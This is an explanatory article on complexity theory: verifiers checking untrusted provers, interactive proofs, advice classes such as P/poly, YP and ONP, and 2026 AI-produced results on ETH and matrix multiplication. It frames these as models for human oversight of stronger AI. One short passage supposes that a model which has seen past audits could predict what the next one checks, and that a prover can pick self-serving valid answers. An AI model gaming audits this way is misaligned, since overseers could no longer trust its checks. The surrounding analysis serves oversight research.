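# What complexity theory says about verifiers given untrusted advice

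## Verifiers, provers and the problems they can decide

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by the resources, mainly time and memory, that a computer needs to solve them. Part of the theory concerns a verifier, which has limited resources and must decide whether to accept a claim. A stronger party, the prover, supplies hints or answers but may lie, so the verifier may use them only after checking them. A person or a weak AI model is in the same position when checking the work of a stronger model.

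Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007) opens its chapter on the subject with a passage by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), who wanted a theorem-proving procedure to make it possible to prove a true theorem, impossible to prove a false one, and easy to check a proof. They did not mind how long the prover had to compute.

### Yes-or-no problems and five classes

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem is a set of strings. Any input, whether a number, a map or a formula, can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, and the set contains exactly the strings for which the answer is yes. For example, "Is this number prime?" becomes the set of strings that encode primes. Deciding a problem means determining, for every possible string, whether it belongs to the set. A problem therefore covers all possible inputs rather than a single number or map, and its difficulty is measured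 by how fast the work grows as the inputs get longer.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed *k*, it finishes within roughly *n*^k steps on every input of length *n*. For an input of length 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the gap with two old arithmetic methods. Euclid's method for checking whether two numbers share a factor takes at most about five divisions per decimal digit, so a pair of 400-digit numbers needs no more than 2,000. Trial division, which searches for a number's factors by dividing it by each smaller number in turn, takes about as many divisions as the number itself. For a number with only 60 binary digits, that can be more divisions than the age of the universe in seconds.

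**P** is the class of problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than 1 is in P, because Euclid's algorithm does it in polynomial time.

**BPP** (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the corresponding class for a computer that may toss coins. On every input it must give the right answer with probability at least 2/3. The usual example is polynomial identity testing, which asks whether two algebraic expressions made of additions and multiplications always agree. Multiplying everything out can take exponential time. It is quicker to substitute random numbers for the variables and compare the results. If the expressions differ, a match is unlikely as long as the numbers come from a large enough range. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli et al., 2026) reported in early November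 2026 that the best methods without coins still took exponential time in general. Many theorists expect that coins never help this much and that P = BPP, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, noted that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October 2026 did not include a proof.

**NP** (nondeterministic polynomial time) contains the problems whose yes answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is map three-colouring, the problem of deciding whether a map's regions can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A valid colouring is the proof of a yes answer. Nobody knows of a comparably short kind of proof that works for every no answer.

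**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game where two players take turns colouring the regions of a map with three colours, never matching a neighbour, and a player who cannot move loses. The game lasts at most as many moves as there are regions, so a computer can work through every line of play while storing only the current one. This may take exponential time. A winning strategy written out in full may also be exponentially long, because it needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so it is a poor hint.

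**NEXP** (nondeterministic exponential time) is the exponential-time version of NP. The proof of a yes answer may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. One example is deciding whether a map with 2^n regions has a three-colouring, where the map is given as a short program that takes two region numbers and outputs whether those regions touch. With *n* = 60, the colouring would have more than 10^18 entries.

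P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside NEXP; BPP lies somewhere between P and PSPACE. Two classes can still be equal when one contains the other. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than the class of problems decidable in exponential time, which NEXP contains, so P and NEXP differ. No one has proved that P and NP differ, even after a season in which AI systems settled many of the field's other questions. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, writes that he believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% and will not guess whether the proof is a day or a year away.

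Two results from autumn 2026 are related to whether P = NP but do not settle it. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, the standard NP problem about satisfying a logical formula, takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. The new algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), which is less than the hypothesis allowed but still far more than any polynomial. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explained on the Computational Complexity blog that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the algebraic result does not prove P ≠ NP. Results that assume P ≠ NP therefore still depend on an unproven conjecture.

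### Checking a colouring of twenty regions

Suppose a prover claims that a flat map with 20 regions has a three-colouring. There are 3^20, or 3,486,784,401, ways to assign three colours to the regions. If the prover sends a list of 20 colours, the verifier checks that each pair of neighbouring regions has different colours. This takes at most 54 comparisons, because a flat map with 20 regions has at most 54 pairs of neighbours, provided each region is in one piece.

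A modern computer could also find a colouring for a map this size unaided, by brute force if need be. The gap between checking a colouring and finding one widens as maps grow. Checking a colouring of a 200-region map takes at most 594 comparisons, while the number of possible colourings is about 10^95. Clever search methods skip nearly all of those, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every map.

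Two properties make this a proof system. *Completeness* means an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. If the map has a three-colouring, the prover sends it, the verifier finds different colours on the two sides of every border it checks, and it accepts. *Soundness* means no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small stated probability, the *soundness error*. Suppose the map includes Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Each of the four borders the other three, so three colours are not enough, and any list a prover sends must give two neighbours the same colour. A verifier that checks every border will find such a pair, so its soundness error is zero.

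Completeness is a guarantee about the honest prover only, while soundness covers every prover, including a malicious one with unlimited computing power, so the verifier doesn't need to know the prover's motives. Rejection carries much less information than acceptance. If the list of colours contains a clash, this hint was bad, but the map may still have a valid colouring that the prover withheld.

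Suppose the verifier instead picks one border at random and checks only that one. An honest prover still passes every time. A dishonest prover whose list has a single clash among the 54 borders passes with probability 53/54, so the soundness error rises from zero to 53/54. More random picks against the same list reduce the error, which is below one half after 38 picks. Random checking is not worthwhile on a map this small, since 54 comparisons give certainty, but it becomes useful when the proof is too long to read.

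### Repeating a random check

Arora and Barak use a taste test to show how repetition reduces soundness error. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each drink into an unmarked cup and chooses at random which goes on the left. Marla then tastes the drinks and says which is which. If she cannot taste any difference, she is right half the time, so a single round has a soundness error of 1/2. They repeat the test 50 times, and Arthur believes her only if she is right every time.

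A fresh coin flip decides how the cups are placed in each round, so the placement is independent of earlier rounds. If Marla cannot taste the difference, she has at most an even chance of passing each round, whatever happened before it. These chances multiply, so her chance of passing all *k* rounds is at most 2^-k, which is below one in a thousand after ten rounds and below one in 10^15 after fifty.

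All of this fails if Marla can watch Arthur pour. She can then name the right cup without tasting anything, so the error is 1 in a single round and still 1 after 50 rounds. The lazy map verifier has the same weakness. If the prover knows which border the verifier will check, it only needs to give those two regions different colours, and the rest of its list can be wrong. In checks of this kind, the prover must not learn the verifier's coin flips until it has answered.

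Some protocols let the prover see the current round's coins before it answers. The error of each round is calculated on that assumption, and repetition still reduces the error because the verifier has not yet tossed the coins for later rounds.

Repetition can also hurt an honest prover. If Marla can taste the difference but slips once in a hundred tries, she gets through 50 rounds without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Arthur can fix this by allowing some mistakes. If he requires only 40 right answers out of 50, a guesser passes about once in 84,000 attempts, and the honest Marla almost never fails. The standard definition in Arora and Barak also allows for mistakes. Under it, the verifier must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs then shrinks both kinds of error exponentially.

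Repetition can shrink a verifier's error but never remove it. Tolerating some error is still worthwhile because it lets the verifier decide many more problems. Arora and Barak point out that a verifier that questions a prover can decide only problems in NP if its soundness error must be exactly zero. If a small error is allowed, it can decide every problem in PSPACE.

### Oracles

An oracle is a function that a computer can query but not inspect. Each query returns the function's value on one input in a single step, however hard that value would be to compute.

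Suppose only the land registry has a record of which of the 20 regions touch, and it answers questions about one pair at a time. There are 190 pairs, and a verifier working alone might have to ask about all of them to learn the map. Given a proposed three-colouring, it needs to ask only about pairs that have the same colour. If the colours are spread as evenly as possible, that takes 57 queries, which is 133 fewer, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the colouring.

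The registry is an external database. Theorists of AI oversight also use oracles to represent human judgement. A program can ask a person whether a summary is fair and use the answer, even though nobody can write down the rule the person follows.

Adding an oracle can change which theorems hold. A result relativises if it stays true when all parties get access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls the classic result that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no relativising argument can settle whether the two are equal. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that the proof that a verifier can decide every problem in PSPACE by questioning a prover does not relativise. If human judgement is treated as an oracle, one therefore has to check whether each theorem's proof still holds with that oracle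 added.

### Three questions about untrusted hints

Untrusted hints give a strict gain if they let the verifier decide some problem that it cannot decide alone within the same resources. Three-colouring is an example only if P ≠ NP. The form of the help also matters, since a prover may send one written proof, answer questions, or debate a second prover. Such hints differ from advice, which is a string that depends only on the length of the input.

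Soundness limits only false claims, so a lying or self-interested prover can still choose which proof of a true claim to send. A map that has one three-colouring has at least six, because the colours can be swapped. If the town council has decided that red regions get building permits, the prover can send whichever colouring favours its friends. Every one of these colourings passes the check, and the claim that the map has a three-colouring is true. The freedom to pick among messages the verifier would accept is called the prover's free choice. The prover can also leave a true claim unproved by sending nothing.

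The theorems assume a verifier that follows its program exactly, tosses coins the prover cannot foresee, and faces a claim with a definite right answer. These assumptions may not hold when people supervise AI models stronger than themselves. A human supervisor gets tired and can be talked into things. A model that has seen many past audits may be able to guess what the next one will check, much as if a prover could foresee the verifier's coin tosses.

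## When a hint that can be checked gives strictly more power

Every known way of finding a three-colouring takes far more work than checking one, but that does not prove that the verifier needs the prover. To prove that hints give strictly more power, one fixes a budget, such as a number of steps, and shows that for some problem a verifier with untrusted hints can achieve completeness and soundness within that budget, but no algorithm without hints can decide the problem within it.

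One working protocol is enough to prove that a verifier can solve a problem with hints. Proving that it cannot solve the problem without them is much harder, because the proof has to rule out every possible algorithm. Theorists can rarely do this when they count the steps of an ordinary computer, but they have done it when they count only queries to hidden data, bits exchanged between two people, or arithmetic operations.

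### Finding a 1 among hidden bits

Suppose an oracle holds *n* bits and reveals one bit per query. The verifier must decide whether any of them is a 1, and it is limited only in the number of queries it can make.

Without a hint, a verifier that must never err needs all *n* queries in the worst case, because after *n* − 1 zeros the last bit still decides the answer. Randomness reduces this by at most a constant factor. Suppose a randomized verifier makes *k* queries and wrongly answers yes on the all-zero string with probability at most 1/3. If a single 1 is then placed at a random position, the queries hit it with probability at most *k*/*n*, and if they miss, the verifier sees what it would see on the all-zero string. It therefore answers yes with probability at most 1/3 + *k*/*n*. The standard definition requires at least 2/3, so *k* must be at least *n*/3.

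With a prover, the verifier can confirm that a string contains a 1 with one query, because the prover names a position and the verifier reads the bit there. For a million bits, a 20-bit pointer and one query replace at least 333,334 queries. If all the bits are 0, every position the prover could name holds a 0, so the soundness error is zero.

A hint doesn't help in this way with verifying the opposite claim, that all the bits are 0. A prover hiding a single 1 can behave exactly as it would if the string were all zeros, and the verifier notices only if it queries the 1. By the same calculation, the verifier needs *n*/3 queries, however long the hint or the conversation.

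Baker, Gill and Solovay used this kind of search in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (1975) to build an oracle with which P and NP differ. Their oracle hides 2^n bits. A pointer to one of them is *n* bits long, so a polynomial-time verifier can check the bit it points to, but does not have time to search all 2^n. The argument does not apply to an ordinary map or formula, because an algorithm can inspect the whole input and exploit its structure.

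### Comparing two sets

In the set disjointness problem, Alice and Bob each hold a set of integers between 1 and *n* and want to know whether the sets have nothing in common. Together they are the verifier. We count the bits they exchange and the bits in the hint, but not their computation. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that without a prover they need on the order of *n* bits, even if they use randomness, so up to a constant factor they can do no better than have Alice send Bob her whole set.

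If the sets overlap, a prover can simply name a common number. Disjointness resembles the all-zero claim, for which hints were useless, but here a hint does help, because Alice and Bob can do any computation they like on their own sets. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization* (2009), gave a protocol that uses about √*n* log *n* bits. With *n* = 1,000,000 it can run as follows, doing all arithmetic modulo the prime 1,000,003:

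1. Alice writes her set as a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, putting a 1 for each number in the set and a 0 for each number outside it. Bob does the same.
2. For each column, Alice finds the polynomial of degree at most 999 whose values at 1, 2, …, 1,000 are the entries in that column. Bob does the same.
3. Multiplying Alice's and Bob's polynomials for each column and adding up the 1,000 products would give a polynomial *S* of degree at most 1,998. Its value at *i* is the number of elements the sets share in row *i*, so the sets are disjoint exactly when *S* is zero at 1, 2, …, 1,000.
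4. Neither Alice nor Bob can compute *S* alone. The prover, who sees both sets, sends them its 1,999 coefficients, and they check that the polynomial they received is zero at those 1,000 points.
5. Alice then picks a random number *r* from 0 to 1,000,002. She sends Bob *r* and the values of her 1,000 polynomials at *r*. Bob combines them with his own values to get the true *S*(*r*), and compares it with the prover's polynomial at *r*.

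Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,998 agree at no more than 1,998 points. A false polynomial therefore passes with probability at most 1,998/1,000,003, or about 0.2%. Each number takes 20 bits, so the hint is 39,980 bits long and Alice's message is 20,020. With one more bit for Bob's verdict, the total is 60,001 bits, whereas sending Alice's whole set would take a million bits.

Klauck had already shown, in *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* (2003), that even with a written hint the total must be at least on the order of √*n* bits. So the gain for disjointness is proved, and its size is known up to a logarithmic factor.

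### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two *n* by *n* matrices *A* and *B*, the schoolbook method combines each row of *A* with each column of *B*, which takes *n*³ multiplications. Suppose a prover supplies a matrix *C* and claims that it is the product *AB*. Freivalds found in the 1970s that a verifier can check this without multiplying the matrices:

1. Pick a list *r* of *n* random bits.
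2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*, and accept if the two final lists are the same.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes at most *n*² multiplications, so the whole check takes at most 3*n*².

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. If *r* = (0, 1), then *B* times *r* is (6, 8), and *A* times that is (22, 50). *C* times *r* is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects. If *r* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error. Two of the four possible lists *r* expose the error.

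The check catches any wrong matrix with probability at least 1/2. If *C* is wrong in row *i* and column *j*, then once the other entries of *r* are fixed, at most one value of the *j*-th entry can make the two sides agree in row *i*, and a random bit misses that value at least half the time. Drawing the entries of *r* from a million different numbers instead of two cuts the soundness error to at most one in a million in a single round.

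The verifier here must obtain a correct matrix rather than a yes or no, so a strict gain means that no algorithm could compute the product alone in the same time. Until November 2026, nobody could prove a gain of more than a constant factor. The size of the gain depends on the matrix multiplication exponent ω, the smallest exponent of *n* that the running times of multiplication algorithms can approach. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that upper bounds on ω had fallen from Strassen's 2.81 in 1969 to about 2.371 by 2024, while the lower bounds on running time were still only constant multiples of *n*². If ω had been 2, as many researchers expected, Freivalds' check would have been faster than multiplication by a factor smaller than any fixed power of *n*.

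OpenAI's results of autumn 2026 established that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The upper bound came in October, and Shpilka (2026) soon explained it for other theorists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The matching lower bound followed on 24 November. Its proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem shows that those networks cannot become so small.

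The lower bound applies to arithmetic circuits, which are programs that only add, subtract, multiply and divide the entries. It holds over every field (a number system with those four operations), but it does not cover programs that work on the binary digits of the entries. According to Maier, the paper shows that a circuit needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each *n* of at least 2. This is more than the 3*n*² multiplications in the check once *n* is above 1,296. At *n* = 10,000, the check takes 300 million multiplications, while any circuit that computes the product needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, and the schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications.

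OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean version proves that the exponent is 9/4 for circuits without division. Over infinite fields, excluding division doesn't change the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, updated on 5 December, which two separate checking programs accepted.

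Freivalds' check therefore gives a proven gain for arithmetic circuits, and this gain grows as *n*^(1/4). The proof of VP ≠ VNP implies a much larger gain in the same model for the permanent, a polynomial whose value a prover can establish by answering a verifier's questions.

### Hints too short to help

If a hint is short enough, the verifier can do without the prover by trying every possible hint. It checks all 2^b hints of *b* bits and accepts the claim if any passes. Completeness ensures that some hint passes when the claim is true, and soundness ensures that none passes when it is false. A verifier that tosses coins has to repeat each check on the order of *b* times to keep the combined chance of error over all 2^b hints small.

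For an input of length 1,000, a 20-bit hint has about a million possible values, or roughly 1,000². In general, trying every hint of *c* log₂ *n* bits multiplies the work by *n*^c, which keeps a polynomial running time polynomial. Hints of O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a constant times log *n*, therefore never give a polynomial-time verifier a strict gain.

The pointer to a hidden 1 is also only about log₂ *n* bits long, but it does give a strict gain. Trying every pointer takes *n* queries, as many as the verifier needs without a prover. The gain is a factor of *n*, which matters when every query is counted but not when any polynomial number of queries is allowed.

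Allowing a conversation does not remove the limit. Goldreich and Håstad showed in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication* (1998) that if a verifier and a prover exchange *b* bits in total, a randomized algorithm can decide the same problem alone in 2^O(b) time, multiplied by a polynomial in *n*. At most 2^b different conversations are possible, so the algorithm can arrange them in a tree and work back from the leaves. It chooses the prover's message most likely to lead to acceptance at each of the prover's turns and averages over the coin tosses at each of the verifier's. The total time is polynomial if *b* is O(log *n*).

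The count has to include the bits the verifier sends. In the taste test, Marla gives only one bit per round, but that bit answers a question Arthur posed by placing the cups in secret. If the verifier's coins are public, Goldreich and Håstad can count the prover's *b* bits alone, and the exponent rises only to O(*b* log *b*). If the coins are secret, their simulation also needs an NP oracle.

Trying every hint works only because the verifier can recognise a good one. This doesn't work for trusted advice, where a single bit per input length can let an algorithm decide some problems that no algorithm can decide without advice.

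### What depends on P ≠ NP

A polynomial-time verifier that tosses no coins gains power from a single written proof exactly when P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the verifier can decide every problem in NP without a proof, and it can also write the proofs itself. To colour a map with three colours, it would colour the first region, decide whether the rest can be completed, change the colour if not, and move on to the next region. If P ≠ NP, three-colouring is one problem where the proof helps, because it is among the hardest problems in NP. If the verifier may toss coins when working without a proof, the proof adds power only if some problem in NP lies outside BPP, which is at least as strong an assumption as P ≠ NP.

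The more elaborate the help, the weaker the assumptions needed to prove that it adds power. The gain from questioning one prover would follow from P ≠ PSPACE, even if P = NP. Two provers who can't communicate with each other can convince a verifier of any true claim in NEXP. Since P ≠ NEXP is proved, this verifier is known to be more powerful than a deterministic polynomial-time computer.

Experts disagree about how long P versus NP will stay open. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The lower bound for matrix multiplication had changed his view, because he had never expected it to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow, who expects no proof in his lifetime, argued on Computational Complexity a week later that a proof must rule out every efficient algorithm, including every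 possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that theorists have no good way to do this. A reader replied that proving the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did it. That example shows that such proofs can exist, but it does not provide a method for proving P ≠ NP.

Even a proof settling whether P equals NP would not settle how useful hints are in practice. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Existing software could also solve the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP.

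### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP means only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the hardest problems in NP. To say how long those problems take, theorists often assumed the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), until OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a separate algorithm a day later. An internal Claude model had found it on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic formalised it in Lean. Both algorithms count all the solutions of a formula, which is more than refuting ETH required.

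Hundreds of published lower bounds had assumed ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how to rescue many of them with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The paper proved SH equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, since their exponent, *n* log log *n*/√log *n*, eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. For three-colouring a network of *n* points, ETH ruled out every running time of the form 2^o(n), where o(*n*) is anything that grows more slowly than *n*. SH rules out 2^(n^(1−ε)), which is only a slightly weaker bound.

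Under the weaker hypothesis, we cannot distinguish an exponent of *k* from one of *k* log *k*, so bounds that depended on the logarithm need a new assumption. The strong version of ETH (SETH) is also false. Under SETH, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2^n assignments once clauses may be long enough. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) describes how theorists had used SETH to argue that certain polynomial-time algorithms are nearly optimal. Brunner and colleagues note that a related hypothesis, for formulas with clauses of any length, remains open.

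The refutation also weakens the conditional lower bound on the length of hints. The usual hint for 3-SAT is a satisfying assignment, which takes *n* bits. ETH ruled out hints of o(*n*) bits that a verifier could check in polynomial time, because trying all such hints would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. That argument no longer holds, but the same reasoning under the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out hints of *n*^(1−ε) bits.

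The faster algorithms do not extend to every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must form one connected piece of a network. The natural translation of such a problem into 3-SAT uses on the order of *n* log *n* variables instead of *n*. The extra logarithmic factor outweighs the saving, so the translation does not yield a subexponential algorithm.

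No real instance of 3-SAT gets solved any faster either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proved bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that even with his improvements, the algorithm's proved bound beats those of the best earlier algorithms on general formulas only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also showed, within a simplified cost model, that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can beat the earlier ones below about 2^6,000 variables, however well its constants are tuned.

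## Advice that can be trusted and advice that must be checked

Advice depends only on the length of the input, so the same string must work for all 2^n inputs of length *n*, whereas a colouring is a hint for one particular map. The standard definition also assumes that the advice is correct, so the algorithm doesn't need to check it.

**P/poly** contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide with the help of an advice string *a*ₙ for each input length *n*. The length of *a*ₙ is at most polynomial in *n*. The algorithm must answer correctly on every input of length *n* when given *a*ₙ, but it may answer anything when given a different string. The advice doesn't have to be computable.

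P/poly is also the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates for inputs of one fixed length, and its size is the number of gates. The two definitions agree because an advice string can describe a circuit, and a circuit can have an advice string built into it.

### One trusted bit

Computer programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No algorithm can decide which of them eventually halt, so no algorithm can decide whether a string's length is the number of a program that halts. The problem becomes trivial with one trusted bit of advice for each input length. The bit for length *n* is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm outputs that bit.

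An untrusted prover cannot supply this bit, because the verifier has no way to check it. Trying both values doesn't help, since one gives yes and the other gives no. More generally, any problem the verifier can decide with checked hints is decidable, because a slower algorithm can try every possible hint without a prover.

Even trusted advice has limits. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign yes or no to the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. If the advice has 20³ = 8,000 bits, a given algorithm can produce at most 2^8,000 of these assignments.

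### Advice that can only fail to help

Aaronson, in *What is the name of this post?*, complained of the "absurd" power of trusted advice and invited his blog's readers to name a class that avoids it. He settled on **YP**, for "Yoda Polynomial-Time", in *The Learnability of Quantum States* (2007). A problem is in YP if some polynomial-time algorithm meets two conditions:

1. For every *n* there is a string of polynomial length with which the algorithm answers correctly on every input of length *n*.
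2. With any other string, the algorithm gives either the right answer or "I don't know" on each input.

The right advice string works for every input of a given length. A wrong string may fail to work, but it does no other harm.

Suppose a polynomial-time randomized algorithm gives the right answer on each input with probability at least 1/2 and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If it runs 21 times with fresh coin tosses, the probability that a given input gets no answer is at most 2^-21. There are 2^20 inputs of length 20, so the expected number of unanswered inputs is at most 1/2. Some list of 21 coin sequences must then leave no input unanswered, and a prover can send that list as advice. A bad list leads at worst to "I don't know". Problems with such algorithms form the class ZPP, and the same argument for other input lengths shows that YP contains ZPP.

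The verifier in this example may not discover that a list is bad until it receives an input on which all 21 runs fail. *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice* (Aaronson and Drucker, 2010) defined a stricter class, YP\*, in which the verifier tests the string before reading the input, and every string that passes must work on all inputs of that length. According to Hirsch (2026), in *A note on input-oblivious unambiguous hierarchies*, Kämper had already studied an equivalent class in 1991.

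*The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026) splits computation with advice into three jobs. A generator produces the advice from the input length alone, a tester certifies it, and a decoder uses it on the input. P/poly puts no limit on the generator and has no tester. YP\* adds a polynomial-time tester.

YP lies inside P/poly, since a trusted source could send the same advice string. It also lies inside both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, because the right string proves whichever answer is correct. Aaronson asked whether P must equal NP if YP contains all of NP. His readers soon found that no relativising argument can prove that it must. There is an oracle that lets ZPP solve every problem decidable in exponential time. YP and NP both lie between ZPP and exponential time, so this oracle makes them equal, while P is still smaller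 than NP.

### One witness for every yes

YP requires a string that settles both yes and no answers, but **ONP** (oblivious NP) requires only a string that proves the yes answers. A problem is in ONP if it has a polynomial-time verifier such that, for every *n*, a single string *w*ₙ makes the verifier accept every yes-input of length *n*, and no string makes it accept a no-input. A problem is in YP exactly when both its yes answers and its no answers have such shared proofs. Given both strings, the YP verifier outputs "yes" if the first passes its check, "no" if the second does, and "I don't know" if neither does.

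A shared proof is easy to build when few inputs have a yes answer, because the prover can list a proof for each. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich, 2025) gives a natural example. Given a grid's height, its width and a number of colours, can the grid be coloured without single-coloured squares? The three numbers are written as rows of 1s separated by 0s, so an input of length 100 has 98 ones to divide among them, which allows fewer than 5,000 combinations. A list of one valid colouring for each solvable case is therefore a shared proof of polynomial length. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, even a randomised one.

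Nobody has proved that ONP is larger than P, since that would also prove P ≠ NP. It would follow that ONP is larger than P if E ≠ NE, the analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture for time 2^O(n).

### A circuit that claims to find colourings

There are too many maps for a list of this kind. A single colouring also can't work for every three-colourable map with 20 regions. Any two regions are neighbours in some three-colourable map, so that colouring would need 20 different colours. A shared hint therefore has to be something that produces a colouring for each map, such as a circuit.

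Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams (2009) used this idea in *Fixed-Polynomial Size Circuit Bounds* to prove that NP = ONP exactly when P/poly contains NP. One direction is immediate because the shared proof for a problem in ONP can serve as trusted advice. ONP therefore lies inside P/poly, and if NP = ONP, so does NP.

For the other direction, suppose that P/poly contains NP. For three-colouring, the argument runs as follows:

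1. Consider the question "Can this partial colouring of this map be completed?" It is in NP, because a completed colouring proves a yes answer. By assumption, it has polynomial-size circuits.
2. The prover sends a circuit that supposedly answers this question for all maps of the given size.
3. The verifier colours its own map with the region-by-region method that would work unaided if P = NP, but puts its questions to the circuit. It tries red first, then green, and otherwise uses blue, so 20 regions take at most 40 questions.
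4. The verifier checks the finished colouring border by border and accepts only if no neighbours match.

If the circuit is correct, this produces a valid colouring of every three-colourable map, so completeness holds with a single circuit. A false circuit may give any answers to the 40 questions, but the verifier still checks the resulting colouring, and a map with no valid colouring cannot pass. Suppose the map includes Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, and the false circuit answers yes to everything. The verifier then colours the whole map red, finds a clash and does not accept.

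Three-colouring is among the hardest problems in NP, so every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Inputs of the same length may translate into maps of different sizes. The shared hint for the original problem therefore lists one circuit for each possible size.

The proof does not show that ONP contains every problem in both NP and P/poly. As Goldreich and Meir (2014) explain in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly*, a small circuit may decide a problem without helping anyone find proofs for it. To build a proof piece by piece, the verifier must know whether each partial proof can be completed, which may be harder than deciding the original problem. For NP-complete problems, each of these questions can be translated into the other.

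The theorem turns a question about trusted advice into one about checked advice. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems in NP have no polynomial-size circuits. Proving this is equivalent to proving that some problem in NP has no shared proofs.

### Circuits of a fixed size

A more modest aim is to show that, for a fixed *k*, some problem in NP has no circuits of size *n*^k. Fortnow and colleagues proved that this is true of NP exactly when it is true of ONP/1, which is ONP with one trusted bit per input length. The equivalence is surprising because every problem in ONP/1 has polynomial-size circuits.

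The proof covers two cases. If P/poly contains NP, then NP = ONP and there is nothing left to show. Otherwise, 3-SAT needs circuits larger than any polynomial. In that case, the proof pads each formula with extra symbols until the circuit's size is polynomial in the padded length. The circuit is then short enough to serve as a shared hint, but the padded problem still needs more than *n*^k gates. The trusted bit tells the verifier whether there is enough padding, which the verifier could not easily compute on its own.

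Goldreich and Meir extended shared hints to other kinds of proof. In their version of an interactive proof, the prover and the verifier finish talking before either sees the input. The resulting class, OIP, contains exactly the problems in both PSPACE and P/poly. The prover sends a circuit and then proves that it is correct on every input of length *n*. Checking every input in turn takes only polynomial memory, so a verifier can also check the claim by questioning a prover. This result is sharper than the one for ONP because the verifier confirms that the circuit is correct on all inputs of that length, instead of checking each answer as it comes.

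Proofs that the verifier reads in only a few places are harder to share. The usual method builds such a proof from both the input and the hint, so a shared hint does not automatically give a shared proof. Goldreich and Meir showed how to build shared proofs for problems in NP with at most polynomially many yes-inputs of each length, but left open whether this is possible for all of ONP. They also showed that sharing zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, gains nothing over BPP if a coin-tossing algorithm can generate yes-inputs.

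### Two rival provers who know only the length

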